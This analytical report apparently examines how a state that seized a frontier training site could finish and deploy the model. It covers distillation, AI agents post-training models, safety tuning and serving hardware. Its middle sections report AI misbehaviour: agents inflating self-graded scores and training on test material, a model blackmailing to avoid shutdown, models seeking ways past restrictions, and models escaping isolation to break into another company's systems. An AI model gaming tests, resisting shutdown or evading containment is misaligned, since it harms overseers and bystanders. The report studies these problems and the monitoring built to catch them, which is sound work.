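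DeepSeek also distils between its own models. For V4, it trained more than ten specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, then combined them in a single model. The combined model wrote its own answers, and training moved its predictions towards those of the relevant specialist:

loss = Σ wᵢ × D(student, specialist i)

Here wᵢ is the weight given to each specialist, and D measures how far the student's probabilities for the next token are from the specialist's. Matching these probabilities teaches the student more per token than copying finished text, but it requires the specialist's probabilities for the whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. A host could get those from a downloaded model but could not expect them from a paid service. Using a teacher that splits text into different tokens than the student does would take extra work.

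### The allegations against six Chinese companies

US agencies claim that distillation is central to how Chinese companies build their models. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory published in September, accuses six companies of taking billions of tokens from American models without permission:

- DeepSeek allegedly used Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models to improve the reasoning, writing and agent skills of V3 and R1.
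- Moonshot AI allegedly used GPT-4o for Kimi K2 and a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3.
- Alibaba allegedly used Claude and GPT-5 to improve its models' software engineering and customer service.
- MiniMax allegedly copied reasoning and software engineering from Claude and Gemini for its M2 model.
- StepFun allegedly used Claude and GPT models to improve the coding and agent skills of Step 4.
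- Z.ai had allegedly taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026.

The agencies say that this made development significantly faster and cheaper. They call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the copied data.

Several of the models DeepSeek is alleged to have copied, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, came out months after the first versions of V3 and R1, so they could have contributed only to later versions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was released in September 2025, after the period (late 2024 to mid-2025) in which DeepSeek is supposed to have copied it. The list therefore can't explain R1's original scores, though these dates don't refute the allegation.

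Before the advisory, Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek had written that V3-Base trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but DeepSeek says it did not deliberately add such text during the cooldown. That statement concerns pretraining, whereas developers use post-training to teach most of the skills the agencies list. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reported that China responded to the wider American complaints by warning of "countermeasures" if the US tried to constrain China's models.

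CNAS cites Anthropic's report that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute estimates that these contain 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. Divided evenly, that would give each company 12 to 31 times as many tokens as R1's fine-tuning set, but the split was uneven, with MiniMax accounting for more than 13 million of the exchanges.

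How much the companies gained is much less clear. CNAS says that measuring this directly would mean training the same model twice, with and without the copied data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. It argues instead that competent companies would not put so much effort into distillation if it didn't work. It also says that China has few firms selling expert data and practice environments, so developers may depend on American models for them. DeepSeek used its own models to build thousands of environments for V3.2, which weakens the second argument. The first argument is reasonable, but it shows only that distillation helps, not how much.

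Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation lets a company match broad frontier abilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. The reduction can be much larger for a narrow skill. On the MATH test, the Qwen models trained on R1's examples needed multiple orders of magnitude less pretraining compute.

### How much a host could save

A host with a strong base model could get most of its fine-tuning examples by distillation without breaking anyone's rules. The K2 team did this, partly with Kimi K3. If the agencies are right about Kimi K3, some of what K2 learned came indirectly from Claude.

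Distillation could also replace much of the reinforcement learning. For V3.2, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models and had them write examples for the final model. After training on those examples alone, the final model performed slightly worse than the specialists, and further reinforcement learning eliminated the difference. A host with access to a good teacher model could skip the equivalent of R1-Zero, which used more than two-thirds of R1's GPU-hours.

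But a host that only copies a downloadable model will probably end up near that model's level. DeepSeek puts V4's reasoning three to six months behind the best closed models. A host that wanted a stronger model might have no teacher to copy. American companies could also keep their strongest models from the public, as Epoch AI notes.

Other models can still help at that point by writing problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. When DeepSeek tested 50 of its synthetic agent tasks, the model that created them solved only 12%, and the best closed model solved 62%. A host could likewise use an open-weight model to write tasks for a stronger one. The host would then have to run its own reinforcement learning, which requires chips to generate millions of attempts and systems that keep training stable.

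Some of the know-how for this is public. DeepSeek ran into the same routing mismatch as Arcee and Cursor when developing V3.2, and the V3.2 paper describes the same remedy that Cursor does. A competent team could copy the remedy from the paper in days.

Knowing when to distrust a score is harder to learn from a paper. While training R1, DeepSeek found that the score from its helpfulness grader could keep rising while R1 got worse at programming. It therefore used such scores only in the last 400 of the final 1,700 steps. Those step counts suited V3-Base and that grader. A host with a different model would have to find its own stopping point, and would need engineers who kept testing the model on tasks the grader did not score.

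## RSI Arena: AI agents that post-train a base model in six days

A host without such engineers could try giving the work to AI agents. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ten agents could turn a base model into an assistant. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the idea of AI systems that build better AI systems.

### The experiment

Each agent was a frontier model that could run commands, write files and start training jobs on a cluster. All ten post-trained the same base model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 3 billion of its about 30 billion parameters for each token.

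The agents had 144 hours, from 29 September to 5 October 2026, though two joined about two days late. Each could use up to 1,000 GPU-hours for training and $300 of credit to run itself. The GPU limit was less than 1% of the GPU-hours DeepSeek used for R1. It was also about a seventeenth of what Gnani.AI used for supervised fine-tuning alone, on a model of similar size.

The instructions were to produce the strongest possible model, and they did not name any tests. No human chose the training data or wrote the training code. People ran the cluster, though, and stepped in once, when agents were reserving so much memory that chips stood idle.

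All ten agents fine-tuned the model on public instruction data, most often a collection called Tülu 3. Six then used preference optimisation, which shows a model pairs of answers and trains it to favour the better one. Four agents adjusted all the model's weights, while the other six trained LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that take much less memory to train.

The agents spent much of their time getting training to run. The base model had never learned the marker that ends an answer, so it didn't stop writing. Grok 4.7 noticed this within five minutes, but the problem caused failures for every agent. GLM-5.3 kept running out of memory for seven hours, then wrote its own training program, which was about seven times faster. Kimi K3 spent 13 hours on setup and memory errors, and one of its later jobs waited more than 30 hours in the queue. A host would normally need engineers for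 such problems, but the agents got past most of them alone.

### Results

Huang and colleagues measured each model against the version that Nvidia had post-trained itself:

progress = 100 × (model's score − base model's score) / (Nvidia's score − base model's score)

A model that matches Nvidia's version gets 100%, and one no better than the base gets 0%. On GPQA Diamond, for example, the base model scored 14.6 and Nvidia's version 66.0. The model trained by GPT-6 Astra scored 46.0, so it closed 61% of the gap. The overall figure is the median over the 12 ability tests on which Nvidia's version led the base by more than ten points. It excludes safety tests.

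People also voted between pairs of answers without knowing which models wrote them. The ratings below adjust for length and formatting, because voters tended to prefer longer answers with more lists and bold text. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of votes between them.

| Agent | GPU-hours used | Cost of the agent's thinking | Progress | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
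| GPT-6 Astra | 761 | $288 | 76% | 1,095 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 613 | $16 | 57% | 1,002 |
| GLM-5.3 | 932 | $45 | 52% | 1,024 |
| Grok 4.7 | 303 | $299 | 47% | 1,038 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 1,000 | $127 | 45% | 938 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 974 | $53 | 42% | 1,025 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 999 | $116 | 41% | 887 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19 | $7 | 41% | 981 |
| Kimi K3 | 666 | $51 | 35% | 982 |
| Step 5 Preview | 637 | $49 | 32% | 934 |
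| Nvidia's own version | – | – | 100% | 1,094 |

All ten agents produced a working assistant. Using more compute did not reliably help. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 12 hours and 19 GPU-hours, yet voters preferred its model to two models whose agents had each used about 1,000 GPU-hours. Across the ten agents, the correlation between GPU-hours and progress was −0.01. Ten single runs are too few to show that compute doesn't matter, but a host's first problem would probably be using its chips well.

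### How close the best model came

The 76% is a median, and the Astra-trained model did much worse on some of the harder tests. By the same formula, it closed only 14% of the gap on HMMT, a mathematics competition, and 16% on a test of long conversations.

Some of the progress also came from learning to answer in the right format. GPQA Diamond has four options per question, so guessing would score 25%, yet the base model scored 14.6%. The Astra-trained model closed 61% of the gap on that test when measured from the base model's score, but 51% when measured from 25%.

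The comparison also favoured the agents, because Nvidia's version answered with its reasoning switched off. Huang and colleagues published its scores with reasoning on for four of the 12 tests. Using those scores as the target gives the Astra-trained model much lower progress:

| Test | Progress, Nvidia's reasoning off | Progress, Nvidia's reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 116% | 73% |
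| SciCode (scientific programming) | 113% | 65% |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 69% | 21% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 61% | 52% |

One agent, Muse Spark 1.3, did teach its model to reason at length, using public examples of long reasoning. The model scored 66.7% on AIME 2026, against 21.7% for Nvidia's version without reasoning. But even with room for 65,536 tokens, 19% of its answers across all the tests ran out of space before finishing, and voters ranked the model eighth of the ten.

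The near-tie in human votes is also less certain than it looks. The 95% interval for Nvidia's rating runs from 990 to 1,200. In a later round, after the agents had three more days, voters compared the new Astra-trained model directly with Nvidia's version 65 times. They chose Nvidia's answer 39 times and the Astra-trained model's 18 times.

None of the 20 tests involved long tasks with tools, such as repairing software or working in a terminal. The experiment therefore shows only that agents can make a chat assistant, which is much easier than making something like Composer 2.

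### Three more days with human feedback

In the second stage, from 10 to 13 October, each agent received the votes on its own model's answers, another 500 GPU-hours and $150 of credit. Eight of the ten models moved closer to Nvidia's version in the human ratings, and the median gain across all ten was 28 points. The Astra-trained model's benchmark progress rose to 87%, but the median change among the agents was only two points.

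The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash improved the most, at least partly because its answers got longer. It had lost votes in the first stage with very short answers. Its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508, and it went from 207 points behind Nvidia's version to 35 behind.

The experiment can't separate the effect of the votes from that of the extra time. MiniMax M3.1 Flash did not train on its votes, and its model still gained 68 points. That model also lost 18 points of benchmark progress, mostly because many of its answers no longer ended in the format the graders needed. A host that judged its model by user ratings alone could miss such a decline.

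### What human experts still add

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), which has existed since March, is a more controlled test of the same skill. It gave agents ten hours on one H100 chip to improve a small base model on a single named test, using four base models of up to 4 billion parameters and seven tests. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the developers' own post-trained versions.

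Even that overstates what the training achieved, since the base models scored 18.1% when the prompt included solved examples. On narrow skills, though, the agents could beat the developers. One trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a test of calling software functions, while Google's own post-trained version scored 67%.

Scores have risen quickly since then. *TrainExplorer* (2026), published in November, reports 36.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 39.0% for a team of agents running on Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The team closed about 72% of the gap between the base models and the developers' versions, compared with 36% for Opus 4.6.

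The agents are better at carrying out a plan than at changing it. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,338 PostTrainBench runs and found that agents changed their basic method between consecutive training runs only 2.1% of the time. When the researchers gave one agent an AI adviser, the agent adopted all 22 suggestions about details and none of the 21 about switching methods. When a person told the agent once, partway through, to switch, it scored up to 17.4 points higher than when it continued unaided on the same budget.

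This suggests that a few experts supervising many agents could achieve much of what a larger team would. Better software may reduce the need for even those few experts. The agents in *TrainExplorer* choose from methods collected from more than 300 papers and change one part of the training at a time. They switched methods 37.5% of the time, compared with 9.5% for an ordinary agent using the same model.

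Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, compared agents directly with human experts. They recruited 24 researchers, some of whom had recently worked at companies like OpenAI and Google DeepMind, for eight open-ended problems in AI development. The person or model under test only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran them for everyone. The main measure was:

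compute multiplier = compute the expert needed / compute the model needed

Both figures are for reaching the same score, and the expert is the best of at least two who tried the problem. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, so it needed less than half as much chip time as the expert. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because results varied greatly between problems. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, and an expert's cost $9,123, including salary.

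Unlike post-training a general model, these problems came with a fast, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though the drop was not statistically significant and the experts had not faced the harder version. They also found no truly new methods in the 540 final submissions they classified. The lack of new methods matters less to a host than to a frontier company, because the host could make a lot of progress with published ones.

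### Agents a host could run itself

A foreign company could cut a host off from GPT-6 Astra or Claude, but not from a model the host had already downloaded. At least two of the ten agents in RSI Arena, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, have downloadable weights. GLM-5.3 may be a third, since Z.ai's earlier GLM-5 was open-weight.

These three closed 35%, 41% and 52% of the gap to Nvidia's version, well short of Astra's 76%. They would be cheap to use, since inference for each cost between $45 and $116 over the six days at commercial prices.

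Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were closer to the closed models on other tests. Kimi K3 scored 32.0% on PostTrainBench, just behind Claude Opus 4.8 at 32.9%. In TasteVal, GLM-5.3 had a multiplier of 0.59, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, and Kimi K3 had 0.45. On problems like TasteVal's, a host relying on GLM-5.3 would need about 1.7 times as much chip time as a host with a top expert, and a host relying on Kimi K3 would need about 2.2 times as much. A wealthy host with many chips and few model builders could probably accept that.

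A host could also train a downloaded model for this work. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) presents 281 practice tasks built from published research, with public code and data. After training on these tasks, a 9-billion-parameter model gained 8.7 points on PostTrainBench, and a 35-billion-parameter model gained 16.9.

### Safety was not part of the task

The instructions in RSI Arena did not mention safety, and the resulting models varied widely in how safe they were. The StrongREJECT test scores how useful a model's answers to harmful requests are, so a lower score is safer. The base model scored 16.9 and Nvidia's version scored 1.0. The models trained by Gemini, Grok and Muse scored 43.6, 34.4 and 31.4 respectively. Part of the increase came from greater ability, because the base model had often failed to give a useful answer even when it did not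 refuse.

Six of the other models scored 2.6 or less, although no one had asked for safety. They may have learned to refuse from public training data. This behavior was not always stable. The MiniMax-trained model's score rose from 2.6 to 24.5 in the second stage. A host that did not train for safety could end up with either a low-scoring or a high-scoring model.

### From 30 billion parameters to a frontier model

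The extra compute for a larger model would not be a serious obstacle. K2's largest model uses about eight times as many parameters for each token as Nvidia's small one. Training it on as much text as an agent could train the small model on in 1,000 GPU-hours would take roughly 8,000 GPU-hours, or about four hours on 2,048 of the same chips.

Memory would be a harder problem. A full training checkpoint would be about 360 gigabytes for Nvidia's model and 4.5 terabytes for K2. K2's checkpoint would fill the memory of at least 56 H100 chips before training began, and no agent in RSI Arena could use more than 16 chips at once. The agents that trained all the weights had trouble with memory even on Nvidia's smaller model. LoRA would need less memory, but an agent would still have to spread the model over many servers and deal with server failures.

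The host's checkpoint would also have to be good enough. Nvidia's base model had finished pretraining, whereas a seized checkpoint would first need at least a learning-rate decay and some mid-training. A strong base model can greatly reduce the work that remains. *No Second Run* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model that received only a short round of fine-tuning on 6.3 billion tokens, with no reinforcement learning. It averaged 58.4% on four programming and cybersecurity tests, higher than the fully post-trained models in the comparison. The paper cautions that the comparison is not like-for-like because the models were trained differently.

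To produce a competitive coding agent, the host's AI agents would probably also have to build practice environments and run reinforcement learning for weeks. Much of the improvement in RSI Arena came from public instruction data, which contains little like the practice environments that DeepSeek and Cursor built to train coding agents. Distillation could supply examples, but none of the ten agents in RSI Arena attempted a reinforcement-learning run on the scale of R1's.

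Each agent ran only once, so nobody knows how often Astra would repeat its result. A host could run several agents in parallel and keep the best model. The ten agents used 6,905 GPU-hours in total in the first stage, so running all ten on a base model like K2's would take a little over a day on 2,048 chips.

The host would then have to identify the best model without relying on the agents' own reports. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave its first model 98.9 out of 100 on tests it had written itself, but the model had closed only 41% of the gap to Nvidia's version. In PostTrainBench, Rank and colleagues caught Claude Opus 4.6 using test material in training, or otherwise breaking the rules, in 12 of 84 runs. Huang and colleagues found no training on test sets in RSI Arena, but they had kept the tests secret, searched 37 million training records for leaked questions and collected more than a thousand human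 votes. The host would need people who could carry out similar checks.

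## GPT-4: months of safety work and how much a state could skip

OpenAI spent about seven months testing and adjusting GPT-4 between the end of training and its release. GPT-4 is long obsolete, but this is still the best-documented interval of its kind. A host in a hurry might see those months as the easiest part to cut.

### How OpenAI used the time

The dates come from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) and its attached system card, which covers the model's risks. Training ended in August 2022, and OpenAI began recruiting outside experts the same month. It was still changing the model at the end of winter, and the version used for most of the report's multiple-choice exams dates from 1 March 2023. OpenAI's staff tested the launch version for weaknesses on 10 March and released it on 14 March.

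More than 50 outside experts in fields such as chemistry, cybersecurity and nuclear risk red-teamed GPT-4, meaning they tried to make it misbehave. They started with an early version that could follow instructions but had few safeguards. OpenAI turned their findings into training data, for example to teach the model not to explain how to make dangerous chemicals, and then had new versions tested. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources on its own, and concluded that it probably could not yet.

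Much of the safety tuning used reinforcement learning. Part of the reward came from human ratings and part from GPT-4 itself, which used a written set of rules to classify answers as, for instance, well-phrased refusals, evasive refusals, forbidden content or acceptable replies. Training rewarded refusals of harmful requests and helpful replies to innocent ones. An early version had refused to tell a user where to find cheap cigarettes, while a later one suggested tobacco shops and duty-free stores.

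The launch version gave in to forbidden requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5, its predecessor, though people could still trick it.

Seven months is the most a host could save by skipping such work. OpenAI was also making the model more accurate and helpful during that period, and its report doesn't separate the time spent on each aim. Some safety work came earlier, when OpenAI removed some of the erotic material from the pretraining text. A seized checkpoint would already reflect choices of that kind.

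### Equal exam scores

OpenAI gave the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams to both the base model and the tuned model. The base model averaged 73.7% and the tuned model 74.0%. The tuned model did better on 13 exams and worse on 15. Its largest gain was in chemistry, from 58.3% to 71.7%, and its largest loss was in microeconomics, from 90.0% to 76.7%. The microeconomics exam had only 30 questions, so that loss was four answers.

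OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's exam ability came mainly from pretraining. This suggests that a host state could skip safety tuning without making a model much more or less capable.

But the exams suited the base model, because each prompt included questions with worked answers and the model only had to continue the pattern. OpenAI didn't make the same comparison for written answers, because the tuned model's ability to follow instructions would have given it an advantage. The outside experts found the base model so hard to use that the system card compares two tuned versions instead. Tuning also made GPT-4 much better at avoiding common misconceptions.

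The base model had one advantage that an intelligence analyst might value. When it gave an answer a 70% probability, it was right about 70% of the time. After tuning, its probabilities matched its accuracy much less closely.

The near-tie also predates reasoning models. Reinforcement learning made R1-Zero much better at mathematics, so a host can't conclude from GPT-4 that post-training as a whole adds little to a model's abilities.

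### Reviews in 2026

Leading developers now do much of their safety work before a model is finished, which makes the interval harder to measure. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, staff use and public release. A model can move to the next stage only after a review of both the model and its safeguards. The Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), describes what each move involves:

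| Move | What changes | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
| From research to staff use | The model leaves its isolated environment and can reach the internet, staff messages and source code | Tests of its behaviour and of how easily people can monitor it, plus filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons |
| From staff use to release | Many more people use it, some of whom want it to do harm | Further safety tests, automated attacks, a published system card and a look back at alerts from staff use, with outside testing for the most capable models |

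These reviews can stop a release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested a delay. In September 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch* (Smith, 2026) identified the model as GPT-6.1 Astra.

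OpenAI also wants checks during training. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Britain's AI Security Institute writes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now appear during development, which is a reason to start early. A host that followed this advice would need safeguards from its first week of reinforcement learning on the checkpoint, long before it had a product to release.

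The wait before staff can use a model may be fairly short. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposed a legal minimum of 10 days of testing, perhaps rising to 90, before a company could use a new checkpoint for anything else. A 10-day minimum would change little if developers already waited for months. Smaller companies can also release models quickly; Arcee released Trinity's Preview version within about a month of finishing pretraining. A host that copied current practice might therefore be delayed by weeks rather than seven months, unless the tests found something serious.

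### The argument for skipping safety tuning

A government that had just seized a training site would have reasons to skip safety tuning. Refusals exist largely to keep the public from misusing a model and to protect its developer from scandal, and these concerns apply less to a government's own officials. A commercial model may also refuse some of the tasks those officials want most, such as finding flaws in a rival's software. Skipping safety tuning would save time and require fewer specialists, and judging by GPT-4's exam results, it would not make the model less capable. Analysts disagree about whether a model without refusals would also be a greater strategic prize.

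The argument that a state could skip safety work is strong for refusals. But safety work also includes training a model to obey its operator and not to pursue goals of its own, and testing whether that training succeeded. A state has its own reasons to want both the training and the tests.

### Refusing harmful requests

A state could drop most refusals for a small group of trusted users. Companies already do something similar. OpenAI, for example, offers stronger cybersecurity and biology tools only to vetted experts, through programmes called Daybreak and Rosalind.

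A government employee with a grudge could ask the same model for help with a pathogen or an attack on the state's own networks. The state could guard against this by restricting access and logging every request, which may be faster than training the model to tell good requests from bad ones. If it opened the model to the public, it would need refusals after all, and a state that censors its press would probably add some that the original project never planned.

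The host might also train the model to refuse requests without meaning to, as some of the AI agents in RSI Arena did. A host that wanted a particular refusal policy would have to check what its data had taught the model.

### Obeying the operator

No state would want to skip training a model to follow instructions, and skipping it would save little time, because the model learns this mostly from the same fine-tuning that makes it useful.

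A model that follows instructions in a short conversation may not follow them over a long task. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes what happened when OpenAI's staff began using a model built to work alone for long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and asked for help when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way past it. It once did not follow an instruction about where to publish its results. Tests run before staff had access had missed these failures, so OpenAI paused access.

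OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well as a task went on, and that training could improve this. It also built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions, since each step can look harmless by itself. The company later restored limited access and saw no serious evasion of the safeguards in the first few weeks. A state would need the same kind of training and monitoring for any long task it wanted a model to complete unsupervised.

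The host would also have to decide whose orders the model should follow. A multinational project would presumably train its model to follow rules that its members had agreed on, but most of that training comes after pretraining, so a mid-run checkpoint would have few such rules for the host to undo. The host would still need to write its own rules, because a model that obeys anyone with a login could help one ministry spy on another.

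### Not pursuing goals of its own

The best recent evidence on this comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied why Claude 4 sometimes did serious harm in fictional tests, such as blackmailing an employee to avoid being shut down.

In one example, a model was instructed to serve American interests. It learned that managers planned to decommission it, reasoned that this would stop it from serving those interests, and decided to threaten to expose one manager's affair. The model used the goal that the people in charge had given it to justify resisting them. A host government that told its model to put the nation first could run into the same problem.

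Kutasov and colleagues considered whether Anthropic's training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour. They concluded that the main cause was that nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, whereas the tests had the model acting on its own with tools. In situations its safety training didn't cover, the model seems to have fallen back on what it had learned about AI in pretraining, including from a lot of science fiction in which machines turn on their makers. A seized checkpoint would have the same expectations about AI and no safety training.

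The researchers then compared several ways to fix the problem, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4. The figures are the share of test scenarios in which the model misbehaved, averaged over blackmail, sabotage of research and framing people for crimes:

| Training | Tokens (millions) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None of the below | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with the AI behaving well | 30 | 15% |
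| Similar scenarios, with the AI also explaining its values | about 30 | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 | 1% |

The advice examples, in which a person has the dilemma and the AI only discusses it, worked best although they looked least like the tests. The model trained on them also did better on a broader set of checks than the models trained on imitations of the tests. Anthropic saw the same contrast in its products. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such imitations, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

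In another experiment, the team trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act) and on stories about AIs that behave well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the training data contained no examples of blackmail. In separate runs with a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

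These results weaken the case for skipping this training to save time. Three million tokens is about a hundred-thousandth of what the K2 team used for fine-tuning, so the training needs almost no compute, and Anthropic has published the method. The time goes into getting the examples right. Without the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, misbehaviour rose from 1% to 19%.

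A host couldn't just copy the data, either. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, possibly because some of its good behaviour was tied to the Claude character rather than to the model itself. The host would need its own constitution and character, and would have to test the model in every role it planned to use. Kutasov and colleagues warn that other developers may get different results, and that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations nobody tried.

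A newcomer would probably start with the most obvious method, training on scenarios like the tests. Kutasov and colleagues found that this reduced misbehaviour in the tests but not in a separate audit. The newcomer could therefore see a model pass every test and wrongly conclude that the problem was gone.

### Testing before release

A state could drop the parts of testing that exist for the public, such as system cards. It would be unwise to drop the rest, because without tests it couldn't know whether the model obeyed. OpenAI, with years of practice, still combines fixed tests, monitoring and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and its *How we measure alignment* (2026) explains where each falls short.

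Many states have an advantage in testing because they already employ the kinds of weapons and security experts that OpenAI had to recruit for GPT-4. But a secret programme would give up testing by independent outsiders. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how four organisations that study AI systems, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, have begun to assess its models and safeguards from inside the company.

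Reviewers also need independence so that they can oppose a launch. OpenAI's board committee could ask for a delay because it did not answer to the team that wanted to launch. After a seizure, the leaders who had taken the political risk would be eager for results, and the officials reviewing the model would probably report to them. A host could set up a separate review body within days, but its leaders would find it harder to follow that body's advice.

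### The danger to everyone else

If a host deployed its model too early, other countries could be harmed. In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking ability of models with reduced safeguards to see everything they could do. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had told them to target it.

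OpenAI had security staff, monitoring and a motive to be careful. A host with new staff, running a model it only half understood, would probably have less of each. The victim of a similar accident would also have trouble telling it from a deliberate attack, especially if the model belonged to a government that had just seized a training site. The victim might retaliate before anyone had established what happened.

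A more capable model can do more damage. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the first model that the company places in its highest category of cyber risk. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A checkpoint from the middle of pretraining could not do this. A host that finished a frontier run and trained the model to work as an agent might end up with one that has similar abilities, and it would become dangerous at about the same time as it became useful.

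Rivals that expected the host to have a working system within months might shorten their own tests to stay ahead. They could then deploy their models too soon, even if the host never deployed its own.

Containment can be set up faster than a model can be trained to behave well, and OpenAI relies on it most during research, when it trusts its models least. After the July break-in, OpenAI concluded that isolation alone can't contain a highly capable model. It now monitors everything its frontier models do in research and has a central system that can cut off their output within 35 seconds of an order. A host would have to build similar controls on the seized site or check whether the project's own still worked.

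The safest way to use a poorly tested model would be to keep it offline and have people bring it documents or code to analyse. Many intelligence tasks could be done this way. But the state could not use the model for long, unsupervised work on live systems, where a frontier agent would give it the greatest advantage.

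## DeepSeek models on Nvidia and Huawei chips: the hardware a state needs

A host that kept its model offline could run it on a few dozen chips, but finishing the training of a frontier model could take more than a hundred thousand. The condition of the seized site therefore matters much more for training than for running the model.

### Fitting the model into memory

Chips run a model quickly only if its weights are in their own memory. For a model with one trillion parameters, about the size of Kimi K2.5, at one byte per parameter:

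1 trillion parameters × 1 byte = 1,000 gigabytes

Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so an eight-chip server has 640 gigabytes. The model would need at least 13 chips, or in practice two servers, which would leave 280 gigabytes for running the model. At four bits per parameter, it would take up 500 gigabytes and fit in one server. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek trained V4 to work with its experts' weights at four bits, partly to save memory.

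Servers with more memory make this easier. vLLM is an open-source program for running language models, and its guide *DeepSeek V3.1* gives instructions for fitting a compressed copy of that model, a later version of V3, on a single Huawei server with 1,024 gigabytes of memory.

Training needs far more memory. At 12 bytes per parameter, as in K2's case, a full training checkpoint would be 12 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 150 H100s.

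### Why serving works best at scale

A mixture-of-experts model uses only a few experts for each token. R1, for example, selects eight of 256 in each expert layer. The next token may need different ones, so all of them have to be in memory. If R1 served one user at a time, the chips would spend most of their time fetching weights from memory rather than computing.

Batching solves this by processing many users' tokens together, so that the chips fetch each expert once and use it several times. For a batch of B tokens, the average is:

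tokens per expert = B × 8/256

A batch of 32 gives each expert one token, and a batch of 3,200 gives it 100. Large batches need memory too, because the model keeps intermediate results for every conversation to avoid rereading the text before each new token. Spreading the experts over many chips leaves more room for these results on each chip. It also lets the few experts on one chip serve users from the whole group. But the chips then have to send every token to its experts and collect the results, layer after layer, which takes a very fast network.

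Serving a model has two stages, which put different demands on the hardware. The model can process all the tokens in a user's prompt at once, and the chips' arithmetic speed usually limits how fast it does this. It then has to write the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it, and the limit is usually how fast the chips can read their memory. Large services give each stage its own chips so that one user's long prompt doesn't hold up everyone else's answers.

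*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek ran V3 and R1 this way on Nvidia H800s. Groups of 32 chips processed prompts, with nine experts on each chip, and groups of 144 generated the answers, with two on each. Both layouts had room for 288 experts, including 32 duplicates. Each chip also held a copy of another expert that every token uses.

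### DeepSeek's and Huawei's figures from 2025

DeepSeek said it served V3 and R1 on an average of 227 servers, and 278 at the peak, during the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025, according to Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%*. Each server had eight H800s, so the peak was 2,224 chips, slightly more than the 2,048 DeepSeek used to train V3.

Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* reports that the service took in 608 billion tokens and generated 168 billion in one day. At $2 per GPU-hour, the chips cost $87,072 that day. Each user received 20 to 22 tokens a second, so the service must have been generating about 90,000 answers at once on average. DeepSeek also saved a lot of computation by keeping the results for earlier prompts on disk, since 56% of the incoming tokens matched text it had already processed.

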